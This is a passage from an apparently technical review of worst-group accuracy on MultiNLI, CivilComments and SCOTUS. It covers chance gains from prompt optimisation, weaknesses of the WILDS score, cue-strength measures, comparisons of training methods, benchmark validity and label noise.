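$$B(N) = \mathbb{E}_0\big[\hat{\Delta}_{\max}\big]$$

They estimate it with a bootstrap, which simulates new test sets by drawing examples from the existing one with replacement. They do this 4,000 times, using the same draw for every prompt because some examples are hard for all prompts. From each prompt's gain on a simulated test set, they subtract its gain on the real one, which leaves only the noise. The chance baseline is the largest remaining value in each simulated test set, averaged over all 4,000. The noise ceiling is the level that this largest value exceeds only 5% of the time.

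### A chance result on CivilComments and a real gain on MultiNLI

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with the starting prompt | 36 | 33 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Chance baseline | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Noise ceiling | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Probability of at least this gain by chance | 74% | 1.4% |

On CivilComments, the best of the 36 prompts gains 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points it would gain on average by chance alone. A rough calculation confirms the 2.7 points. The 95% intervals for the gains are about 5.0 points wide, so the standard error is about 1.3 points. The largest of 36 independent, normally distributed values is on average 2.1 standard errors above the mean, or 2.7 points.

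Over the whole CivilComments test, Gemma's accuracy on the worse of the two labels rose significantly for 14 prompts and fell significantly for 17. But balanced accuracy did not rise significantly for any prompt, and fell significantly for five. The prompts mostly changed how often Gemma answered "toxic", so prompts that caught more toxic comments also flagged more harmless ones.

The MultiNLI gain is too large to be a likely result of chance. Its baseline is also lower, although nearly as many prompts were compared. *Verbatim* was the weakest genre for every prompt, so every worst-group score came from the same examples. On CivilComments, the weakest identity stayed the same in only 47% of the simulated test sets for a typical prompt, compared with 91% on MultiNLI. When prompts have different weakest groups, their errors have less in common, and the luckiest prompt scores further above the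 rest.

Even on MultiNLI, the result depended on how the optimiser chose its final prompt. Marchenko and Somov simulated 72 selection rules. The chosen prompt was significantly better than the starting prompt in 75% of trials on average when the rule did not penalise long prompts, and in no trials when it did.

### How grouping can hide an improvement

Chance can inflate a worst-group gain, but dividing the test into groups can also hide a real one. On the undivided MultiNLI test, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt. Marchenko and Somov then randomly split the same examples into ten equal groups and compared worst-group scores, using the same model answers. No prompt was significantly better by this measure.

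With ten groups, each group's score uses a tenth of the examples, so its margin of error is about √10, or 3.2, times as wide. The differences between prompts stayed the same size on average but were now too small to detect. With the real genres, two gains remained significant, probably because *Verbatim* was consistently the weakest. A team that finds no significant worst-group gain therefore cannot conclude that its method failed, especially if the test has many groups.

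The worst-group gain can also understate an improvement because another group becomes the weakest. This happened on a third dataset in the study, which contains toxic and harmless comments in six languages. One optimised prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, the weakest language, from 72.1% to 78.2%, but German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the weakest. The worst-group gain was therefore only 2.4 points, although Amharic had gained 6.1. The worst-group gain can never exceed the gain on the group that was weakest at the start, so reporting both is useful.

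### Gains that reverse on other models

Four optimised prompts significantly improved Gemma's performance on the initially weakest group. Marchenko and Somov gave the same prompts to GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. With the starting prompts, both models were about as accurate as Gemma and performed poorly on largely the same groups. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy on the initially weakest group, in percentage points. APE and GEPA are two of the prompt optimisers.

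| Prompt | Group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | *Verbatim* | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GEPA | *Verbatim* | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, one run | Amharic | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, another run | Amharic | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |

None of the gains carried over, and the three losses on *Verbatim* were statistically significant. If the gains on Gemma's test had been due to chance, the prompts should have had almost no effect on another model. The significant losses suggest that the optimisers had fitted the prompts to errors specific to Gemma. The evidence is limited to four prompts and two datasets, and CivilComments had no significant gain to transfer. Still, a team that switches models should test its prompts again, since testing cost less than $2.50 per dataset in this study.

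### Does the WILDS score only measure how often a model says "toxic"?

Researchers, including those behind *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), still use the WILDS score, which is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, each defined by an identity and a label. Marchenko and Somov object that a prompt can raise this score by lowering accuracy on the label that the worst group doesn't have.

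With the starting prompt, Gemma's worst-group score was 53.0%, and the weakest group was non-toxic comments that mention Black people. For 32 of the 36 other prompts, the weakest group was non-toxic comments that mention either Black or white people. Errors in these groups are false alarms, so the score fell as Gemma answered "toxic" more often (rank correlation −0.90).

One prompt from APE shows the exchange between the labels:

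| Comments that mention Black people | Starting prompt | APE prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on non-toxic comments | 53% | 75% |
| Accuracy on toxic comments | 82.4% | 60.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.7% | 67.9% |

Accuracy rises by 22 points on the harmless comments and falls by almost as much on the toxic ones. Gemma now answers "toxic" less often, but it is no better at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones.

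BERT with ordinary training does worst on toxic comments, so answering "toxic" more often raises its score. Opposite changes in two models can therefore raise the WILDS score, which makes it hard to interpret without knowing which group was weakest.

Despite this criticism, the score still has some use because it limits how much a model can gain by exchanging one kind of error for another. With the APE prompt, accuracy on toxic comments about Black people is 60.8%, so the WILDS score cannot be higher than that. The 22-point improvement on harmless comments can therefore raise the score by at most eight points. Across all 36 prompts, the largest WILDS gain was 6.5 points, below the noise ceiling of 8.0. No gain was statistically significant, so a team that checked for chance would not have mistaken any of these changes for an improvement.

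The correlation is also strong because Marchenko and Somov compared prompts that differed mainly in strictness. All the prompts ran on the same model and barely changed its ability to tell toxic comments from non-toxic ones. Among models that differ more in this ability, the WILDS score should depend less on how often they answer "toxic".

Balanced accuracy can hide a model's reliance on identity words. If a mention of an identity makes a model answer "toxic" more often, accuracy falls on non-toxic comments and rises on toxic ones, and the two changes can cancel out. They partly cancel out in Koh and colleagues' results for DistilBERT with group DRO, where accuracy on non-toxic comments differs by 20 points between those that mention Black people and those that mention Christians, but balanced accuracy differs by only five points (75.9% compared with 80.9%).

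The WILDS score does draw attention to such false alarms. With the starting prompt, Gemma wrongly flagged almost half of the harmless comments about Black people, but its balanced accuracy of 67.7% does not show this. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports the same weakest group for another CivilComments model, with an accuracy of 44.0%. The clearest solution is to publish accuracy on each label for every identity, since both summary scores can be calculated from it.

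### What large models score on the standard groups

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published scores for current frontier models on the standard groups of any of the three datasets. Work on these groups still mostly uses small fine-tuned models, such as the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in *UNMASK*.

On CivilComments, the closest result is Gemma's 53.0%, which is similar to the score of an ordinarily trained DistilBERT. But DistilBERT missed toxic comments, while Gemma flagged harmless ones as toxic. The two scores also come from different test sets.

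Like the DistilBERT model trained with group DRO, Gemma wrongly flagged harmless comments about Black and white people most often. If Gemma had no training on CivilComments labels, that dataset cannot be the only source of the pattern. Gemma may have learned a similar link between identity and toxicity from other text, or harmless comments about race may be harder to judge. Asking the model to be more lenient did not solve the problem. Across the eleven one-line edits, it still flagged 41% to 61% of the harmless comments about white people.

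Even older large language models seem to have no published scores on MultiNLI's negation groups. Their average accuracy is known, and is not always higher than that of smaller fine-tuned models. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large beat a prompted GPT-4o-mini on MultiNLI in nearly all the conditions tested, which included slang and typing errors.

Marchenko and Somov have published their models' answers, so anyone could sort the MultiNLI examples by negation without rerunning the models. But only about 2.6% of the non-contradictions in Sagawa and colleagues' training data contain one of the four negation words. At that rate, about 64 of the 2,500 non-contradictions in the new test would contain one, so accuracy on them would be uncertain by about ten points either way. Entailment and neutral would also share a group, because the models only classified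 pairs as contradictions or not.

Several large models have classified Supreme Court opinions, but the available results are for all cases together. Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025), in *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court cases*, used 8,419 decisions in 15 categories:

| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 78.5% |
| Legal-BERT, pretrained on legal texts | Fine-tuned | 79.3% |
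| DeepSeek | Fine-tuned, with an added output layer | 82.4% |
| Llama 3 | Two methods: a prompt alone, or with retrieved documents | 55.4% and 33.2% |

Ortega and his co-workers give conflicting accounts of which Llama score belongs to which method. They credit prompting for DeepSeek's lead, but they had also fine-tuned that model and given rare categories more weight. The two Llama methods used no fine-tuning and did much worse, so the table is better evidence for fine-tuning than for prompting. DeepSeek could also read up to 5,000 tokens of an opinion at once, about ten times as many as BERT.

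*Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda et al., 2025) found a similar advantage for fine-tuning. With a prompt that described the categories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each identified the issue area in fewer than 75% of cases. Across 260 legal classification tasks, Claude reached 78% accuracy, compared with 87% for a fine-tuned Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. On most of the ten tasks that *Lawma* examined closely, such a model needed only a few hundred labelled examples to match Claude.

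Part of the difference may come from the Supreme Court Database's rules for separating issue areas. Labelled cases show a model how coders apply these rules, but a short description of the categories may omit them. A prompted model could then score poorly on an issue area because it draws the boundary differently, even if it understands the opinion and uses no misleading cue.

Prompted models also seem to have trouble identifying the direction of a decision. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, it did no better than always giving the most common answer. Their fine-tuned model was 30 points more accurate. If a prompted model has as much trouble with the Supreme Court's own decisions, it is unlikely to use direction as a shortcut to the issue area.

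## What the three tests share and where they differ

MultiNLI, CivilComments and SCOTUS all measure worst-group accuracy, but they differ in almost everything that determines it. The table uses the groups from Gee and colleagues and adds the 16 overlapping groups from the WILDS version of CivilComments.

| | MultiNLI | CivilComments | SCOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Does one sentence follow from another? | Is a comment toxic? | Which area of law is an opinion about? |
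| Attribute | One of four negation words in the hypothesis | A mention of one of eight identities | Liberal or conservative decision |
| Source of the attribute | Word match | Crowd raters | Expert coding |
| Visible in the text? | Always | Usually, sometimes only by implication | Rarely, because it depends on the issue and the winner |
| Number of groups | 6 | 4, or 16 overlapping | 22 |
| Smallest test group | 886 | 6,063 of the four, or 520 of the 16 | 3 |
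| How training and test data differ | Random split | Different news articles | Different periods |

In all three tests, the test data have nearly the same mix of groups as the training data. Of the MultiNLI hypotheses with a listed negation word, 76.1% are contradictions in the training data and 76.6% in the test data. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic in the training data and 16.6% in the test data. Yang and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that holds in training but not in testing, so by their definition none of these test sets contains one. A model that relies on a cue such as negation gains as much average accuracy on the test data as on the training data. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem because it does not depend on the mix of groups.

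### How much the attribute improves a guess

Suppose someone has to guess the label of a training example without reading it. The best guess is the most common label. If the person also learns the attribute, the best guess is the most common label among examples with that attribute. The resulting gain in accuracy is a simple measure of how strong the cue is:

$$\text{Gain} = \sum_a \max_y P(y,a)\;-\;\max_y P(y)$$

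| | Without the attribute | With the attribute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 68,897 / 206,175 = 33.4% | (67,376 + 11,158) / 206,175 = 38.1% | 4.7 points |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 238,523 / 269,038 = 88.7% | (148,186 + 90,337) / 269,038 = 88.7% | 0 |
| SCOTUS | 1,570 / 7,417 = 21.2% | (869 + 925) / 7,417 = 24.2% | 3.0 points |

All three cues are weak compared with the background in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs. Knowing the background there raises the accuracy of the best guess from about 77% to 95%.

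However, this measure registers an attribute only if the attribute changes which label is most common. In CivilComments, the share of toxic comments is twice as high when an identity is mentioned, but "non-toxic" is still the better guess, so the gain is zero. If both labels get equal total weight, knowing whether a comment mentions an identity raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50.0% to 60.2%. The same reweighting gives a gain of 4.7 points on MultiNLI and 4.1 on SCOTUS. The cue in CivilComments thus goes from the weakest of the three to the strongest, although the comparison is rough because the datasets have 2, 3 and 11 labels. This agrees with Koh and colleagues, who found that the weakest group changed from toxic to non-toxic comments once they balanced the labels.

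A strong cue adds little to overall accuracy if it is rare. Only 7% of MultiNLI's hypotheses contain a listed word, but for those, switching the guess from "entailment" to "contradiction" raises accuracy from 10% to 76%. In SCOTUS, the attribute is available for every case, but the best guess is right only 24% of the time for either direction. The overall gains, 4.7 points in MultiNLI and 3.0 in SCOTUS, don't show how much stronger the MultiNLI cue is when it appears.

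The calculation also doesn't account for whether a model can find the attribute in the text. In MultiNLI the attribute can be a single word, such as "never", but Fang and colleagues' BERT could hardly predict the direction of a Supreme Court decision from the beginning of a case summary.

### Measuring the cue and the imbalances separately

Yang and colleagues measure the link between attribute A and label Y with normalised mutual information. It is based on entropy, H, which is high when a value is hard to predict. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces the entropy of the label:

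$$\text{norm}\,I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}, \qquad \text{norm}\,H(Y) = \frac{H(Y)}{\log k}$$

The first formula gives 0 if the attribute and label are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The second measures how evenly the k labels occur, giving 1 if they are equally common, and it also works for attributes. The values in the SCOTUS column below come from applying both formulas to Gee and colleagues' counts, since Yang's team did not include that dataset.

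| | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | SCOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between attribute and label | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Evenness of the attribute | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Evenness of the labels | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

These figures explain why Yang and colleagues list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone. Negation is rare in it, but its labels are almost perfectly even, and its value of 0.04 looks negligible compared with the values of at least 0.11 for all four datasets that they mark for spurious correlation.

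But a rare attribute can never score high on this measure. Even if every hypothesis with a listed word were a contradiction, MultiNLI would reach only about 0.12. The paper also gives Cramér's V, which also measures association, on a scale from 0 to 1. MultiNLI scores 0.25 and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled by hair color, scores 0.31. CelebA counts as a case of spurious correlation and MultiNLI does not, so the classification depends partly on the choice of measure.

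The 0.67 figure for CivilComments also needs correcting. Yang's version has 148,304 training entries, probably because it leaves out comments that mention no identity and repeats a comment for each identity it mentions. About 17% of these entries are toxic, compared with 11% of all the training comments. In the four-group version, label evenness is 0.51, so the class imbalance is worse than it appears in the table.

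### Which methods help with which problem

Yang's team trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets. In one experiment, they split each model into its output layer and the rest of the network, which produces the internal representation of the input, and trained one of the two parts on balanced data. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training, in points, as Yang and colleagues report it:

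| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute value missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Output layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Balancing the output layer helps a great deal with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but not with attribute imbalance. This fits the results of last-layer retraining, which did well on CivilComments and poorly on MultiNLI.

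The main comparison of methods used no group labels, either for training or for choosing settings, so methods that normally work with groups had to treat each class label as a group. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used the same software but gave the methods group labels. Its results are in the last row of the next table.

| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
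|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Full label balancing by weights | 64.2% | 59.3% |
| Milder label balancing (square root of the weights) | 63.8% | 68.6% |
| Output layer retrained on balanced labels | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO, labels only | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 75.6% | 72.5% |

No method without group labels beats ordinary training on MultiNLI by more than half a point. The class labels are already balanced, so weighting them changes almost nothing, and the two-point differences between the balancing methods and ordinary training roughly indicate the size of chance variation. With group labels, group DRO gains more than nine points. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that current methods make little progress on attribute imbalance therefore holds for MultiNLI only without group labels, which a simple word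 match can supply.

On CivilComments, full balancing does worse than ordinary training, while milder balancing gains five points. Full balancing may overcorrect and make the model flag too many harmless comments about Black people. Partial balancing also did better than complete balancing in the study that used three non-toxic comments for every toxic one.

The choice of settings matters on CivilComments too. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training with an ideal rule that already knows the worst-group accuracy on the test set. Stopping at the best overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 13.7 points below the ideal on CivilComments and 3.7 points below it on MultiNLI. Stopping at the best accuracy on the worst-performing class reduced those gaps to 3.2 and 1.9 points. A team without group labels can therefore avoid most of the loss on CivilComments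 by tracking accuracy on each class separately.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower precision on the label where precision is lowest. Precision for "toxic" is the share of flagged comments that are toxic. Suppose one model catches 60% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, and a second catches 80% and wrongly flags 12%. If each model is equally accurate on all groups with the same label, worst-group accuracy rises from 60% with the first model to 80% with the second. But with 11.4% of comments toxic, as in the test set, precision falls from 72% to 46%, so more than half of the comments the second model flags are harmless.

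### Do the benchmarks agree on the best method?

Using the published scores of Yang's team, Bell and colleagues found that a training method that wins on one benchmark often doesn't do well on others. Methods' scores on Waterbirds are negatively correlated with their scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, animals and plants in different settings. Last-layer retraining, the best method on Waterbirds, is second worst on NICO++.

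They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- Ordinary training has to do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods have to get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark has to rank methods in the same way as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones. This is convergent validity, a term from the theory of measurement.

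The last criterion needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues argue that mutual information is not enough, because it ignores the model. If someone replaced the backgrounds in Waterbirds with random noise but kept the background annotations, mutual information would stay the same, although no model could use the cue. They instead train one model in the ordinary way and another with equal weight for every group, and compare how probable each finds the correct labels of the worst test group:

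$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{equal weights}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

A high K means that discouraging the cue helps the worst group a lot. K rose when the researchers strengthened the link between bird and background, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. To test convergent validity, they checked whether a benchmark agrees less with others whose K is further from its own. A larger value in the last row below means this pattern is clearer.

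| | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy across groups, ordinary training | 10.8 | 19.4 | 12.7 |
| Standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods | 10.9 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| K | −0.15 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Convergent validity | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

MultiNLI meets the first two criteria but fails the third. Bell and colleagues stress that they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI for a purpose its creators did not intend, not the dataset itself. CivilComments does better than MultiNLI on every row except the second.

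Both verdicts are open to doubt. K depends on the type of model, and the paper warns against comparing the K of an image model with that of BERT. It therefore leaves CivilComments out when it recommends methods based on the most similar benchmark. But the comparison includes only two text datasets, so the convergent validity of each must rest mainly on comparisons with image datasets. If the difference in model type is a good reason not to match CivilComments with another benchmark, it is also a good reason not to fail MultiNLI on these comparisons.

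K may also be a poor measure for MultiNLI in particular. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, weighting the groups equally did slightly worse on MultiNLI than ordinary training, while group DRO gained 11 points. A negative K could therefore reflect a weak remedy rather than the absence of a problem. Bell and colleagues recalculated K with group DRO, and the two versions correlated at 0.97 across all their datasets and artificial variants, but MultiNLI could still be an exception. They also give a single learning rate for training these models, 0.001, which is 100 times the default that Yang's team used for BERT. If they used it for the text models, those models may have trained badly, although the benchmarks ranked similarly at other learning rates.

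Neither team tested SCOTUS. SCOTUS meets the first criterion if one accepts 22 groups, some with only a handful of test cases. It seems to fail the second, at least for groups defined by direction alone, since all but one of the methods Chalkidis and colleagues tried scored within 1.7 points of each other. Checking the third would require a comparable legal benchmark.

### The case for keeping them

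Besides ranking methods, a team can also use MultiNLI's six groups to check whether its own classifier mishandles negation, regardless of how methods rank elsewhere. The smallest group has 886 test examples, and anyone can reproduce the grouping with a few lines of code.

Disagreement between benchmarks can also be useful if one knows what each contains, and the criterion of convergent validity requires dissimilar benchmarks to disagree. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and lowered it for BERT on MultiNLI. These results suggest that the method corrects a model's tendency to predict the common label but does not teach it to compare sentences. An average over both datasets would suggest only that the method is mediocre.

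CivilComments has another advantage over Waterbirds, which uses artificial images. The comments in CivilComments are real, and misclassifying them has real consequences. If researchers dropped MultiNLI, CivilComments would be the only text benchmark left in this comparison.

The case for SCOTUS in its present form is weaker. The opinions are a good test of legal classification, but the worst group has only three cases, too few to compare methods. Researchers could train several models, each time holding out a different part of the data, and pool the results to test on all 9,262 opinions. The smallest group would then have 38 cases, but training and test cases would no longer come from different periods.

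### An accurate group can still depend on the cue

All the scores so far direct attention to the group with the lowest accuracy. *Fisher-Glass Learning* proposes another way to find groups that deserve attention. For each example, the method takes two numbers: z, which reflects how strongly the model favours a label, and b, which reflects the attribute. It then asks how much of z remains in a group after subtracting whatever b could reproduce. In its simplest form, the remaining information is

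$$F_g = \min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_g\big[(z - c\,b)^2\big]$$

A low value means either that the attribute could account for most of the model's score or that the score was already close to zero.

On CivilComments, *Fisher-Glass Learning* applied this to a simple classifier based on word and word-pair frequencies. Non-toxic comments that mention Muslims had the least information, and the classifier was right on 60.1% of them. Its accuracy was lowest, at 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. The two measures differed even more in one Waterbirds experiment, where land birds on land had the least information but an accuracy of 97.3%. The lowest accuracy there was 56.5%, for water birds on land.

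This does not establish that the classifier relies more on identity in comments about Muslims. Replacing the identity annotation with random numbers changed the paper's overall measure of information for CivilComments only from 0.587 to 0.588, so the low value must have a source other than the identity annotation. On Waterbirds, the same replacement raised the measure from 0.266 to 0.482, which suggests that the background mattered there.

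A separate experiment in *Fisher-Glass Learning* is much better evidence. The author cut the birds out of the Waterbirds test images and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either of the same type as before or of the opposite type. The first kind of replacement is a control, since it involves just as much editing but leaves the cue in place. These are the average accuracies over five training runs:

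| Group | Original image | New background, same type | New background, opposite type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 98.9% | 99.3% | 72.6% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 72.3% | 99.2% |
| Water birds on land | 42.3% | 40.6% | 92.3% |
| Water birds on water | 92.0% | 93.2% | 40.6% |

When land and water backgrounds are swapped, the groups exchange scores almost exactly. Accuracy on water birds originally shown on land, the worst group, rises to 92.3%, so those birds were not harder to recognise than the others. Accuracy on water birds originally shown on water was 92.0%, but more than half of that depended on the water. Reliance on the background caused both the low score and the high one, but worst-group accuracy reports only the low one.

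### Tests that would isolate the cue in text

Text has no background that one can cut away, but comparable tests are possible for all three datasets.

A balanced test set, in which all groups are the same size and the attribute no longer predicts the label, is the least demanding option. For MultiNLI, it would contain 886 pairs from each group. A model that always answered "contradiction" when it saw a listed word, and was otherwise perfect, would average 67% accuracy on it instead of 98%. On a balanced version of CivilComments, a model that always answered "non-toxic" would drop from 89% to 50%. A balanced SCOTUS test set would have only 66 cases, too few to be useful.

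With real models, a balanced average can be misleading. Liu and colleagues' six MultiNLI accuracies for ordinary training have a balanced average of 81.3%, only slightly below the usual average of 82.4%. The cue lowers accuracy on neutral hypotheses and entailments but raises it on contradictions, so the effects partly cancel out in the balanced average.

For MultiNLI, the closest equivalent of the background swap is the kind of rewrite in *UNMASK*, which removes the negation word but keeps the label. *UNMASK* reports the effect on the probability of "contradiction", and the next step would be to measure accuracy on neutral hypotheses before and after the rewrite. In Liu and colleagues' figures, accuracy on neutral hypotheses is 67.9% with negation and 81.8% without. Accuracy on the rewritten sentences should rise toward 81.8% if the negation word causes the gap, but stay near 67.9% if the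 sentences are difficult for other reasons or have wrong labels. As a control, one could rewrite another part of each sentence and keep the negation word.

Tests of this kind can also reveal differences between models trained on the same data, which measurements of the dataset cannot. *UNMASK* reports that BERT relied on patterns linked to contradiction that RoBERTa, trained on the same MultiNLI examples, did not rely on. In film reviews, the same procedure found no pattern that the classifier relied on, and retraining against the patterns linked to a label did not help. A link in the training data is therefore a reason to run the test, but it does not show that a model relies on the pattern.

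In CivilComments, one could replace the identity in a comment and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" could become a question about tall and left-handed people. But a group's history affects how people read a remark about it, so the new comment might deserve a different label, and raters would have to judge it again.

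Koh and colleagues' DistilBERT was 20 points less accurate on harmless comments about Black people than on harmless comments about Christians. CivilComments includes the share of raters who found each comment toxic, so researchers could investigate this gap without rewriting any comments. They could match harmless comments about the two groups by their share of toxic votes. If the gap disappeared among matched comments, the explanation would be that discussions of race contain more borderline remarks. If it persisted, reliance on identity words would be more likely. The comparison could understate that reliance, however, because raters may also react to identity words.

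In the Supreme Court corpus, changing "affirmed" to "reversed" would reverse the direction of many decisions, but the opinion's reasoning would then contradict its result. A simpler test is to hide the sentences that state the outcome and see whether the model's predictions of the issue area change. Cases could also be matched by issue, since the Supreme Court Database distinguishes about 260 of them. For example, a search-and-seizure case that the police won could be paired with one from the same years that the defendant won. If the model identifies the issue area equally often in both kinds of case, the direction of the decision probably doesn't affect its predictions.

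### Wrong labels can increase reliance on a cue

Wrong labels are harder to separate from reliance on a cue, because they may cause it. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, studied this with a linear model that has enough parameters to memorise its training data. The model can either learn the real features and memorise the examples with wrong labels, or learn the cue and memorise the examples where it fails. Memorising makes the parameters larger, and training tends toward the solution with smaller parameters.

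Take 1,000 examples in which the cue agrees with the correct label 900 times. With no wrong labels, a model that uses the cue has to memorise 100 examples, and a model that uses the real features has to memorise none. Now flip 20% of the labels at random. The real features fail on 200 examples. The cue fails on 180 of the 900 where it used to work, and on 80 of the other 100, which makes 260. The advantage of the real features has shrunk from 100 examples to 60. In general, with n examples, a cue that is right with probability γ and a share η of wrong labels, it is

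$$n\,(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

If the cue is also simpler to learn than the real features, this smaller advantage may no longer outweigh the cue's simplicity. In simulations, Qiao and Low found that wrong labels raised the error on minority groups much more than on majority groups, and that more training data reduced both.

The effect may be smaller in practice. When Qiao and Low added wrong labels to real datasets, methods that resist such noise in theory did not clearly outperform ordinary training. They suspect that reliance on spurious correlations is weaker in real data than in their simulations.

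MultiNLI would be convenient for measuring the effect of labelling mistakes, because only 3,513 training pairs combine a listed negation word with the label "entailment" or "neutral". Each of those labels reflects one worker's judgement, and several people could check them all at modest cost. Retraining BERT on the corrected labels and testing it on a corrected test set would show how much of the low score on neutral hypotheses with negation comes from mistakes in the data.
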